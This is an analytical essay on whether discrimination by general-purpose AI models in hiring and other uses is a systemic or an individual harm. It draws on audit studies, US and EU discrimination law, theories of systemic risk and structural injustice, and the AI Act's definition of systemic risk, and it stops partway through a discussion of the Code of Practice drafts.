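# Whether discriminatory outputs of general-purpose AI models are a systemic harm or only individual ones

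## Discriminatory outputs and the people they reach

An employer has several hundred applications for an entry-level job and asks a large language model which applicants to call. Two of the applications list the same school, grades and past employers, and are identical except for the names. The model recommends calling the applicant whose name is distinctive of white Americans, but not the one whose name is distinctive of Black Americans.

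Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested this situation 24,024 times on each of fourteen models. They took about 6,000 real American job postings, wrote matched pairs of invented candidates for each, and told the model to act as a hiring manager and reply with a single word. They also set the randomness of the replies to zero, so that only the name could account for a difference. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs, just under 6%.

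The white candidate won 953 of those split pairs and the Black candidate won 443. Some splits would probably occur even if race played no part, because models react to small changes. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which edits with no demographic meaning also changed the results. Splits of that sort should favor each candidate about equally, so the evidence of discrimination is the surplus of 510 pairs out of 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. Several newer models favor the Black candidate, which is also discrimination. A real applicant never sees the matching application, and even someone who saw both could not tell whether a particular rejection was due to discrimination or to the model's sensitivity to small changes.

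### One model behind many products

GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI did not build for hiring, is a general-purpose model. It can do many different tasks, such as drafting a letter, summarising a contract or correcting code, and companies can build it into many products. In its guidelines on such models, the European Commission (2025) says this breadth is why they matter so much to the spread of AI. The legal definition in the EU's AI Act, which the Commission reproduces in a set of questions and answers, requires the same two features: the model must be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and others must be able to integrate it into a variety of "downstream" systems, meaning products built on top of it.

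The developer, which EU law calls the provider, is the company that trains and releases the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model on people, such as an employer screening applicants or a bank sorting loan requests. Often another company stands between them. It rents access to the model over the internet, writes standing instructions for it, connects it to a database of candidates and sells the result as recruiting software. The employer who buys that software may not know which model it uses. Because leading models are expensive to train and cheap to rent, many sellers use the same few. Access is also easy to get, and Gao and colleagues reached their fourteen models, from eight developers, through just three commercial access services.

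Some companies train a released model further on material from their own trade, but this seldom makes them its developer legally. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide to the AI Act, a company becomes the developer only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the extra training must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A recruiting firm that tunes a model on a few thousand old job adverts falls far below that threshold.

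People who chat with a general-purpose model know they are talking to one, and they may ask it what salary to request or whether a pain needs a doctor. When a deployer builds a model into its product, the people affected may never learn that a model was involved. An applicant, for example, sees only a rejection email.

Nobody seems to have measured how much hiring passes through general-purpose models. The best recent figure covers AI of every kind. SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025, and 27% reported AI in recruiting. Sixty percent of the largest organisations used AI somewhere in their human-resources work, against 33% of small ones, so the share of applicants who encounter such a tool may well be higher than the share of employers who use one. Not all of this use involves selecting candidates, since the recap of the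 findings that SHRM (2026) published in March lists writing job adverts alongside résumé screening among the common uses. Other polls give far higher numbers. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that 79% of 1,000 American hiring managers said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring, but this includes a lot of administrative work, and the poll came from Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé tools. AI has spread faster in medicine. According to the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, 81% of American physicians used some form of AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023.

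### Direct discrimination and disparate impact

An output is discriminatory if it treats people worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age, or if it disadvantages a protected group without justification. These two criteria correspond to two legal ideas.

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of the trait itself. The surplus of split pairs in the hiring test is an example, with the small complication that names were the model's only indication of race.

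Disparate impact does not require such a reaction to the trait. *The Big Ten*, a commentary by the employment law firm Constangy, explains it as a theory under which a neutral policy can make an employer liable. EU law has a close counterpart, indirect discrimination. An employer might tell the model to mark down applicants with gaps in their work history. The instruction does not mention sex, but it will disadvantage women more than men wherever more women have taken years out to raise children. That alone does not make the practice unlawful. Under American law, the employer can defend the practice as "job-related and consistent with business necessity", in the National Law Review's phrase.

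Direct discrimination and disparate impact require different tests. Swapping the names on otherwise identical applications can expose direct discrimination, but it cannot show the effect of the rule on work gaps, because both versions contain the same gap. To find disparate impact, testers have to compare how real groups of applicants fared, which can reveal a disparity even when the model ignores names.

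The usual measure for comparing groups is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a model advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the rates are 0.50 and 0.35, and the impact ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7. The callback gap, the difference between the two rates, is 15 percentage points.

The two measures can rank the same cases differently. In the best-known field experiment on names, published by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan in 2004, American employers called back about 6.5% of applicants with Black names. Gao and colleagues report a gap of 3.2 points, which implies a rate of about 9.7% for white names and a ratio of about 0.67. The gap is roughly a fifth the size of the one in the worked example, but the ratio is slightly worse because employers called back so few applicants overall. The ratio can also change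 sharply in small samples. If 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women are selected, it is 0.6, and selecting one more woman raises it to 0.8.

In the United States, that last value is the threshold in the "four-fifths rule", set out in federal guidelines of 1978. A ratio below 0.8 was a signal to look more closely, and the employer could still try to justify the practice. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law on discrimination at work, has just rescinded the guidelines. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports the final rule, and TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* gives the vote as 2–1, on 8 December 2026. Employers remain liable for disparate impact under Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination, and the EEOC's abstract, quoted by the National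 Law Review, leaves other agencies free to keep applying the guidelines. The EEOC had already shifted its priorities, and its enforcement plan puts claims of disparate treatment first, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*. The impact ratio can still be calculated, but the 0.8 threshold now has less official support.

### Lost opportunities, worse service and demeaning portrayal

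Discrimination is most tangible when somebody is denied a job interview, a loan or a flat. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) call this material harm and discuss it alongside two other kinds of harm in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, an early overview of the field by researchers mostly at the AI company DeepMind.

A model can discriminate by working less well for some groups. Users in those groups get less accurate answers, or have to ask a question three times before the model interprets it correctly, even though nobody refuses them anything. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,725 descriptions of AI risks from 74 earlier frameworks and has a separate category for this problem, "unequal performance across groups". It lists extra effort and the alienation of users among the negative effects.

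The other kind of harm is demeaning portrayal, where what the model writes about a group does the damage. Stereotypes are the obvious example. Weidinger and colleagues add a less obvious one, text in which a "family" always consists of a father, a mother and a child, which leaves out everyone who lives differently. Slattery and colleagues put portrayal and unfair treatment in the same category, which shows that where to draw the line between them is a choice.

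One use of a model can do several of these things at once. Keita and colleagues gave five models the same résumés in male and female versions and asked for a salary estimate and a short recommendation. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a recruiter, estimated the man's pay at $899 more on average across 2,484 résumés. It also described the woman with more words for warmth and fewer for drive and competence. This second finding needs careful interpretation because the researchers changed more than names and pronouns. They also wrote "understanding" into a woman's profile and "technical" into a man's, and the models' choice of adjectives largely followed that wording.

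These harms differ in how easily a victim can come forward. A rejected applicant at least knows of the rejection, but a user who gets poorer answers cannot see the better ones that others receive. A stereotype in a million generated stories may wrong a whole group without giving any one person a case that a court could hear.

### How bias gets into a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In the process it learns grammar, facts, and any regular associations the text contains between kinds of people and kinds of work. Weidinger and colleagues trace most of the harms in this area to training text that includes harmful language and represents some social groups far more than others. Sparse coverage also causes harm, since a model trained on little text in a dialect or language will tend to handle it badly.

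The developer then trains the model further to make it helpful and inoffensive, rewarding some kinds of answer and discouraging others. This can reduce a bias or overcorrect it. In the test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names, while the models released from 2024 onward favoured Black names or showed no clear preference. The researchers suspect that changes in this further training caused the shift, but they infer this from the pattern across release dates and did not experiment on the training itself.

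A third source is the instructions given to the model by the deployer or an intermediary software company, which the developer doesn't control. These tell the model what role to play and what to look for, and their wording can change the result. Keita and colleagues had each model read the applications once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior human-resources expert. In a check on 300 résumés, with the descriptive wording made identical for both sexes, a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of four models when the model played the recruiter, but in only one when it played the senior expert. An employer could therefore widen or narrow a gap by changing a line of instructions that has nothing to do with sex, and a developer who had tested the model under a single role could miss this effect.

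### Who has to look

A discriminatory output has causes in several places, and the person it affects can see none of them. The law has to assign responsibility for finding the problem. One approach is to treat each such output as an individual wrong. The search then starts after a decision has been made about someone, when that person suspects unfair treatment and brings a complaint or lawsuit, usually against the deployer. The duty to fix the problem covers only that case or that employer's practice.

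Rules for particular uses can make some of the search for discriminatory outputs happen earlier. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes employment as a "high-risk" field under the AI Act, where a hiring system must pass an assessment before it goes on sale and deployers must then monitor it and report serious incidents. These duties apply to the hiring system and do not by themselves require anyone to examine what the general-purpose model inside it may be doing in many other products.

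The other answer is that discrimination by such a model is a systemic harm, though people often conflate the several senses of "systemic". On this view, the developer should test for discrimination before and after release and reduce any it finds in the model itself, even if no one has complained. The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", but how far its definition covers discrimination is debatable.

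If the law treats discriminatory outputs as individual harms and relies on complaints, a gap of two percentage points may affect thousands of hiring decisions without giving any applicant reason to suspect it. Treating them as a systemic harm and putting the duty on developers has a different problem, because developers will have to answer for uses they cannot observe and instructions they did not write. A model that passes the developer's tests may still discriminate once an employer has told it what to look for.

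## What it means for a harm to be systemic

People who call a model's discrimination systemic may mean any of five things. The harm may reach many people. The harms may have one cause and so occur together. A group, or society as a whole, may suffer something beyond the losses of its members. A failure may spread from one institution to the next, as it can among banks. Or a neutral rule may carry an earlier disadvantage into a new decision.

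These are separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. The list is also incomplete. For example, *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) ties systemic discrimination to an organisation's culture or structure, as when a restaurant places its staff to satisfy customers' discriminatory requests.

Five invented cases help to keep the meanings apart:

- A bank's model refuses one woman a loan because of her sex.
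- Ten thousand organisations make one discriminatory error each. The errors have different causes and hurt different groups.
- Thousands of employers screen applicants with the same model, which lowers one group's callback rate by a single percentage point. Five million members of that group apply.
- One man applies to forty employers. They all use the same model, which marks him down for his age, and they all reject him.
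- A chatbot repeats a stereotype about an ethnic group to millions of users, without refusing anybody anything.

### What a one-point gap adds up to

Suppose the group's callback rate would have been 10% and the model lowers it to 9%. The five million applicants then receive 450,000 callbacks instead of 500,000. Of the 4.55 million who are rejected, 50,000 would have received a callback without the model's bias. A rejected applicant who blames the bias therefore has about a 1 in 91 chance of being right, and has no way to find out whether they are.

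The employers can't see the gap either. If 25,000 of them each receive 200 applications from this group and 200 from the group that the model favours, a typical employer calls back 18 people from this group and 20 from the other. Chance alone commonly shifts that difference by about six callbacks, so a shortfall of two is not evidence of a real difference. An employer would need roughly 13,500 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a conventional statistical test. The impact ratio, 9% / 10% = 0.9, is also above the old 0.8 threshold.

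Someone who tests the model directly is in a much better position. In a test as large as Gao and colleagues', a one-point surplus would be about 240 matched pairs, roughly half of what they found for GPT-3.5-turbo.

The figure of 50,000 assumes that employers follow the model's advice, but some recruiters will not. An employer with a fixed number of interview slots will give the lost callbacks to other people, so the total number of callbacks need not fall even though one group receives fewer.

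### Large numbers and a common cause

The 10,000 unrelated errors are a good test of whether numbers alone can make a harm systemic. An investigator who examined them all would find no common cause to fix. Complaints and lawsuits suit such errors at least as well as a duty on developers would.

Counting victims also makes the label depend on how popular a product is. A model that wrongs one user in 100,000 will wrong 10,000 people if it has a billion users and ten if it has a million, though it behaves identically in both cases. If numbers were enough, "systemic" would mean only "large". The number of victims does matter for setting priorities, because preventing 10,000 errors is worth more effort than preventing ten, but it doesn't help identify where to direct that effort.

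A common cause makes a harm systemic. If each of the 25,000 employers had a one-point bias and a coin toss decided which group it favoured, individuals would still lose interviews unfairly, but the biases would mostly cancel out, typically leaving one group with a net loss of a few hundred callbacks. If all the employers used one model with the same one-point bias, they would all favour the same group, and the other group's net loss would be 50,000 callbacks.

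Human prejudice doesn't cancel out either. The employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment made their decisions separately and still favoured white names by 3.2 points overall. A common cause can be as diffuse as a culture, then, and this kind of harm is much older than AI. What a shared model changes is the remedy. Nobody can retrain the recruiters of 25,000 companies at once, whereas a developer can correct one model for every deployer that uses it. (A developer's mistakes travel just as easily, so an overcorrection will also reach all those deployers.)

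If forty employers reject a man because they all rely on the same model's judgement, his rejections have a common cause even though he is the only victim. Had the employers assessed him independently, a bad assessment at one would have been only weak evidence about his chances at the next.

### Failures that spread between institutions

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, define it as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to breakdowns in its parts, and treat clustered failures as the sign of it. They found that economists used the term for three things. The first is a shock big enough to hit most of the economy at once. The second is a chain reaction, in which Bank A defaults on a debt to Bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital, and B then defaults on Bank C. The third is indirect. When one bank is in trouble,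 depositors and lenders look for others with similar investments and withdraw their money before they know whether they need to.

Chain reactions of bank failures have been rarer than commonly believed. When the Continental Illinois Bank failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits in it or had lent it money. The federal deposit insurer protected them all. Congressional staff calculated that without this protection, 27 banks would have become insolvent if creditors had lost 60 cents on the dollar, and none if they had lost ten cents. Kaufman and Scott conclude that trouble in American banking spreads almost exclusively to banks with similar exposures. They wrote five years before the 2008 financial crisis, so their evidence can't settle how dangerous chain reactions are now.

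Their distinction between passing on a failure and sharing an exposure is still useful for AI. Employers that use the same biased model share an exposure, but one employer's bad rejections do not cause another's. Nothing breaks down, either. A bank that loses its deposits fails, but an employer that turns away good applicants may hire slightly worse people and never notice. By the strict financial definition, none of the five cases is systemic.

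The word has since acquired a wider meaning. Carey (2025) reports in *Regulating Uncertainty* that in 2003 the OECD applied it to risks that affect systems on which a society depends, such as health, transport and telecommunications. Carey argues that the EU's AI Act departs further from the financial usage. In finance, the failure starts inside a set of connected institutions and spreads through them. The Act also covers harm that arises from a model's interaction with society, and Carey's examples include the reinforcement of structural inequalities. Someone who denies that discrimination is a systemic risk because nothing collapses is using the financial meaning, and may agree on every fact with someone who uses the wider one.

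### Earlier disadvantage and neutral rules

Discrimination can also spread along one person's career. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, give this idea an exact form. They treat a hiring decision as one point in a network of decisions, where the choices of a teacher or a former employer affect what the recruiter now sees. For two groups of people who entered that network equally qualified, they split the average gap in treatment into two parts:

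total discrimination = direct discrimination + systemic discrimination

The direct part of discrimination in hiring is the difference in how a recruiter treats people whose applications are the same apart from their group. The systemic part is the gap between groups that would remain if the recruiter judged everyone by the rule used for one group, because discrimination elsewhere has already made the applications different.

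Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants could all do a job equally well. Because earlier employers discriminated, 80% of the white applicants have an unbroken work history, compared with 60% of the Black applicants. A model with no information about race screens them and advances 50% of the people with unbroken histories and 10% of the people with gaps.

White applicants: (0.8 × 50%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 42%

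Black applicants: (0.6 × 50%) + (0.4 × 10%) = 34%

Two people with the same history have the same chance whatever their race, so direct discrimination is zero and the whole gap of 8 points is systemic. If the model also reads names and lowers every Black applicant's chance by 5 points, the Black rate falls to 29% and the total gap grows to 13 points, of which 5 are direct and 8 systemic. A test that swaps the names on identical applications would detect only the 5 points of direct discrimination.

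The size of the systemic part depends on which earlier decisions the researcher includes. If the researcher includes only the current decision, the systemic part is zero by definition. If the researcher includes every earlier decision and assumes that the groups started out equal, the entire raw gap counts as discrimination. In the example, the 8 points are systemic because discrimination by earlier employers caused the difference in work histories. If a factory closure had caused it, the same screen would produce the same percentages without any systemic discrimination in this sense. Bohren and colleagues think researchers can't avoid this choice and want them to make it openly.

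American law has dealt with such rules for decades, one employer at a time. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in an earlier version of *Systemic Discrimination*, use the example of the Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high-school diploma for internal transfers. The rule applied to everyone, but it excluded Black employees who could do the work and had no diploma, partly because of discrimination in schooling. The Court found the requirement discriminatory because it was irrelevant to the jobs. So a lawsuit can still address a harm that is systemic in this sense, at least when the rule is visible and the employees know that it has held them back.

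To see how much disadvantage carries over from one job search to the next, Bohren and colleagues sent invented applications to American automotive firms. Among applicants without work experience, those with distinctively white names received callbacks 13 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Among applicants with one previous job, the gap was 4 points. But a previous job raised the callback rate by 10 points overall, so anyone denied a first job because of discrimination would also be at a disadvantage in the second round of hiring. Combining these results with data on local vacancies and a survey of hiring managers, the researchers estimated that about half of the discrimination in the second round was systemic. They had chosen these firms because an earlier study found especially large racial gaps there, so the share may well be different elsewhere.

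The one-point gap can also reduce callbacks for later applications. Suppose one in five of the 50,000 lost callbacks would have led to a first job. Then 10,000 people apply for later jobs without that experience on their résumés. If the experience would have raised their callback rate by 10 percentage points, they lose about 1,000 more callbacks each time they all apply for another job, even if the next employer's screen is unbiased.

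In another experiment, Bohren and colleagues gave invented résumés male or female names and had a language model write a recommendation letter for each. The language of the letters differed markedly between men and women. Real hiring managers then assessed the candidates and assigned men with men's letters a 21% higher wage than women with women's letters. When the women had men's letters, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The managers were treating men and women roughly alike and reacting to the letters, so they were using the model's biased output as ordinary evidence in their own decisions.

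*What Makes Systemic Discrimination, "Systemic?"* (2024) offers a rival account, in which discrimination is systemic through amplification, when an initial injustice grows because the people it affects also influence one another. This is a stricter test than whether one person carries a disadvantage from job to job, and none of the five cases includes enough detail to show whether it is met.

### Harm to a group or to society

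Some harms to a group may go beyond the losses of its individual members. Smuha (2021) argues this in *Beyond the individual*, using the example of a facial-recognition system that is biased against people of colour. A person who suffers discrimination because of the system suffers an individual harm. Everyone else, including people it never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and the system damages that interest too. Smuha uses "collective harm" to mean only the sum of the harms to members of a group, and "societal harm" to mean harm that goes beyond that sum, which other writers call collective.

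Society's loss could still be just the sum of individual losses, with bystanders included. If every bystander has an interest in living among equals, each loses a little, and those losses add to the total. Smuha treats the societal interest as different in kind from individual interests, but the example doesn't rule out this simpler reading. The distinction may not matter much in law, since courts usually require claimants to show an injury of their own, which a bystander can't do.

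Even a single discriminatory loan refusal violates the principle of equal treatment. If that were enough to make it a societal harm, every case of discrimination would be one. Smuha answers that societal harm typically comes from widespread or repeated use of a practice rather than a single occurrence. Scale is therefore still relevant, as a condition that helps turn many individual wrongs into a different kind of harm.

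Smuha also explains why individual remedies tend to miss such practices. People often do not know that a system has harmed them, which Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem. Even if they know, the loss may be too small to justify the cost of a challenge, which is the threshold problem. The one-point gap is an extreme case of the knowledge gap problem. Smuha compares such harms to pollution, where a single discharge may do little damage but many together do a lot. EU environmental law requires impact assessments before certain projects go ahead, and it lets members of the public challenge some official decisions without proving harm to themselves. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) has since applied this reasoning to AI that influences consumers' behaviour. Its *Collective Societal Risks* (2026) describes harms that accumulate from many individually lawful practices.

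The political theorist Iris Marion Young focused on how harms are caused. Her *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003) opens with the case of a woman named Sandy. As *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (Blog of the APA, 2025) retells it, Sandy is a single mother of two who is close to homelessness because of ordinary changes in the property market. Every landlord and estate agent she meets obeys the law and treats her decently. She still suffers an injustice, because nobody in a rich society should be so insecure about housing while others benefit from the practices that cause that insecurity.

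In Young's example, the injustice is structural because Sandy has nobody to accuse. The number of victims can't be what makes it structural, since the example concerns only one person. A man rejected by forty employers that use the same model is partly in Sandy's position, since each employer may have bought the software in good faith. But one model produced all forty rejections, and its developer could change it, while Sandy's trouble has no such source. A shared model can therefore make discrimination less structural in Young's sense than the scattered prejudice of many recruiters, because the harm then has something close to a single author.

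The stereotype case depends most on collective harm, because there may be no individual losses to add up. People who believe that demeaning a group wrongs it in itself will need no further evidence, while those who count only effects will want to know whether people who read the stereotype go on to treat the group worse. Adding up individual losses is also not enough to explain the objection to the one-point gap. If the favoured group gains every callback that the other group loses, the gains and losses cancel out across society, so the objection has to be about how the model distributes opportunities.

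Applied to the five cases, the meanings give these verdicts:

| Case | Many people | One cause | Collective harm | Spreading failure | Inherited disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One refused loan | No | No | No | No | No |
| 10,000 unrelated errors | Yes | No | Doubtful | No | No |
| One-point gap, 5 million applicants | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | Later, through lost experience |
| One man, forty rejections | No | Yes | Doubtful | No | Later, through a gap in his work history |
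| Stereotype, millions of users | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | Only if it affects later decisions |

The one-point gap and the stereotype are the strongest candidates for the label "systemic". Unlike the 10,000 unrelated errors, the harms in each case have a common cause, which is also why correcting the model is worthwhile.

### Four criteria for systemic risk from AI

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) combines several of these meanings into a single test. It compares definitions from fields including finance, complexity science and nuclear safety, and draws four criteria from them: the scale and scope of the expected damage, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms, the possibility that the damage is irreversible, and complexity, meaning connections through which a failure can spread in ways that are hard to predict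 or contain.

They also describe four levels at which such a risk can arise:

- Single model: many organisations depend on one model, and its faults appear in all of them. Their example is a biased language model that distorts hiring, lending and content moderation together.
- Several models: different models fail in the same way, for instance because their developers trained them on similar data.
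- Model and platform: a model inside a large online platform creates feedback loops or helps to spread harmful content.
- Model and institution: a public body or financial firm builds a model into important decisions. Predictive policing can send officers where past bias sent them, and so entrench the pattern.

Hacker and colleagues concede that individual discriminatory outputs are not a systemic risk. They argue that discrimination becomes a systemic risk when a model trained on skewed data repeats it across millions of interactions. They conclude that large-scale discrimination "clearly merits" the label "systemic risk", and they separately interpret the AI Act as covering it.

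The support for this case varies by step. They argue for the criteria by tracing them through earlier definitions. They also explain how a single model's bias can reach several sectors at once, citing research on shared algorithms. But they mostly assert that discrimination meets the criteria, and they cite no evidence at that point.

On complexity, they argue that models reinforce stereotypes that influence people's chances in employment, housing and credit. This is plausible, and the experiment with recommendation letters shows that a model's wording can influence a manager's decision, but it does not show a cascade across sectors. On collective harm, they claim that compounded disadvantages reshape social structures and political processes. The hiring experiment by Bohren and colleagues supports the claim that disadvantages compound, at least between two rounds of job applications. The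 claim about political processes needs quite different evidence.

Irreversibility is the weakest step. Hacker and colleagues say that apologies and model updates cannot undo the effects of exclusion. That is true of an interview someone missed two years ago, but also of the single refused loan, which they do not regard as systemic. The bias itself can change quickly, as it did between GPT-3.5-turbo and the later models that Gao and colleagues tested. Establishing irreversibility would require showing that the damage to a group persists or grows after the model has changed.

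Hacker and colleagues consider the criterion of scale met when discrimination affects "substantial portions" of protected groups across the EU, but they set no threshold and do not specify what counts as being affected. If discrimination lowers the callback rate for five million applicants by one percentage point, for example, the number affected could be all five million, who face worse odds, or only the 50,000 who lose a callback.

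## How EU law treats discrimination by the most capable models

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. This duty covers discrimination only if discrimination meets the Act's definition of a systemic risk. If it does not, developers have no duty under these rules to look for it, however many people a biased model affects.

The rules apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate other models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese company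 DeepSeek's R1 model. By its developer's account, R1 took too little computing power to cross the threshold, but the Commission could still designate it on other criteria, such as how many businesses and people use it.

Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a risk from a general-purpose model is systemic only if it meets three conditions. It must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models. It must have a significant impact on the EU's single market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the series of companies between the developer and the people affected.

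### Spread and market impact

Discrimination easily meets the definition's requirement that the risk can spread. In the hypothetical case of the one-point gap, thousands of employers use the same biased model. This meets the requirement even if their instructions change the size of the gap.

The market requirement is harder to apply because discrimination is mainly a wrong to people. Hacker and colleagues consider two interpretations. The narrow one counts only effects on trade and business. This would fit the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise rules for the single market. The broad one, which they prefer, counts damage to fundamental rights as an effect on the market, because law creates the single market and those rights are among its basic rules. The definition partly supports this reading, since it lists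 harm to fundamental rights as a possible source of market impact. Hacker and colleagues concede that the wording is not conclusive, because a developer or regulator would still have to show the market impact itself.

They argue that discrimination also has economic effects. Biased hiring makes employers worse at matching workers to jobs, and biased credit scoring restricts some groups' access to capital. They do not estimate these losses, which could be small. If the 50,000 callbacks that one group loses all go to equally able people from another group, employers are no worse off. The broad interpretation therefore supports including discrimination in the definition much more strongly than the economic argument does. The Act gives no figure for how large a "significant" impact must be under either interpretation.

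### Three readings of "specific"

Most of the legal dispute concerns the requirement that a risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. Hacker and colleagues describe three ways to read this requirement.

Under the strictest reading, a type of risk is not systemic if less advanced models also pose it. This would exclude discrimination, since GPT-3.5-turbo already favoured white names in 2023, but also help with cyberattacks or bioterrorism, since older models pose those risks too. The legislators probably did not mean to leave the category almost empty.

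On another reading, a risk is specific to the most advanced models if it is significantly higher for them than for other models. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For example, an older model might give someone planning a biological attack a little help and a new model far more. Both models pose the same type of risk, but the new model's capabilities increase it. If old and new models are about equally dangerous in some respect, the risk is not systemic on this reading, even if both are very dangerous.

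The loosest reading requires only that the most advanced models have the capability behind the risk, even if many other models share it. Producing text is such a capability, so discriminatory recommendations would meet the requirement without any evidence about how old and new models compare.

Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be more open, but they conclude that the comparison of levels prevails. They give three reasons: the Code of Practice describes the relevant capabilities narrowly, the Commission's guidelines assume that high-impact capabilities do not include generic text generation, and Article 51 ties those capabilities to benchmark results and computing power. The Code and the guidelines are weak evidence, since they only interpret the Act. The argument from Article 51 is better, because legislators would have had little reason to identify high-impact capabilities by computing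 power if they had meant something that nearly every language model can do.

They also find support in Recital 110. A recital is an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret a law's articles but cannot override them. This one, which Holistic AI's *Recital 110* reproduces, says that systemic risks increase "with model capabilities and model reach", which suggests that systemic risk is a matter of degree.

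The same recital is the best textual evidence that discrimination counts as a systemic risk. It includes "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among the possible systemic risks, and "model fairness" among the factors that influence them. It also says that models can cause "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies". The mention of individuals means that the legislators did not treat individual harm and systemic risk as mutually exclusive.

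None of these phrases settles the case of biased hiring. "Discriminatory content" fits a stereotype in a chatbot's answer better than a rejected application, and the passage about harmful bias belongs to a list of concerns that "international approaches" have identified as needing attention. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the legislators intentionally took almost all of that list from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for organisations that develop advanced AI. One of the three, Laura Caroli, worked on the Act as a European Parliament staff member, which gives the claim about intent some authority. Still, the recital is compatible with the view that bias could be a systemic risk in general and yet count for a particular model only where greater capability makes it worse.

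### Whether bias grows with capability

If the law compares levels of risk, whether discrimination counts as systemic depends partly on whether larger models are more biased, and Hacker and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Research by Anthropic found that larger models trained further on human or AI feedback can show less of certain explicit biases. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that scale often amplifies bias, based on the intuition that more training text contains more of society's prejudices. Jeong and colleagues (2024) compared many models and found that bias depended on the model and the context, and that larger models were not necessarily fairer. Other research cited by Hacker and colleagues found that implicit bias, which appears in a model's associations rather than in open statements, seemed to increase with size in two model families, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT.

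The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, points to a similar pattern for dialect in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). CDT describes research in which larger models understood African American English better and were also more prejudiced against it.

Most of these comparisons concern a model's size, but the Act is about capability. Further training can change a model's abilities and biases without making it larger. The studies also predate the current frontier models. In tests that change only an applicant's name, the gap between groups has sometimes reversed direction in newer models, which reduces discrimination only if the gap is also smaller.

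Different forms of discrimination can warrant different conclusions, because explicit bias may fall as models improve while implicit bias or prejudice against a dialect rises. If the legal test compares levels of bias in more and less capable models, a developer could have a duty to address only the forms that increase.

Hacker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that large-scale discrimination, taken as a whole, qualifies as systemic. Where evidence is missing, they rely on how the models are used. They argue that the most advanced models are especially likely to serve many purposes and that people trust them more, so their bias does more damage even if it is no stronger in any single decision.

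Suppose an older model screens one million members of a group and lowers their callback rate by two percentage points, so they lose 20,000 callbacks. A more capable model lowers the rate by only one point but screens five million members, who lose 50,000 callbacks. The risk to each applicant has halved, but the group loses 2.5 times as many callbacks.

There is a clear reason to count the total harm, since the concern is risk to society and a model's capability is often why so many organisations adopt it. But the definition mentions reach separately, as one way a risk can affect the market. If wide use also made a risk "specific to" a model's capabilities, almost any fault of a popular advanced model would meet both requirements, and the word "specific" would exclude very little.

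Hacker and colleagues also apply the argument inconsistently. They note that more advanced models make fewer false statements, and they see at best a "narrow road" to treating such statements as a systemic risk under the Act. Yet wider use and greater trust would increase the harm from false statements just as they increase the harm from bias.

The link between capability and use is also an assumption. An employer that screens thousands of applications has a reason to choose a cheap model over the most capable one. To show that use makes discrimination specific to the most advanced models, someone would have to measure which models employers and lenders rely on.

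### The Code of Practice from first draft to final text

The Act leaves many details to the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. The Code's successive versions show how the experts changed their minds about discrimination.

The first draft, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks that signatories would have to address. One was large-scale discrimination, which it defined as the large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities or societies. CDT (2024) objected that "large-scale" could lead developers to neglect small minorities, whom the right to non-discrimination most needs to protect. It also considered "illegal" too narrow, because nobody yet knew exactly how discrimination law applied to these models.

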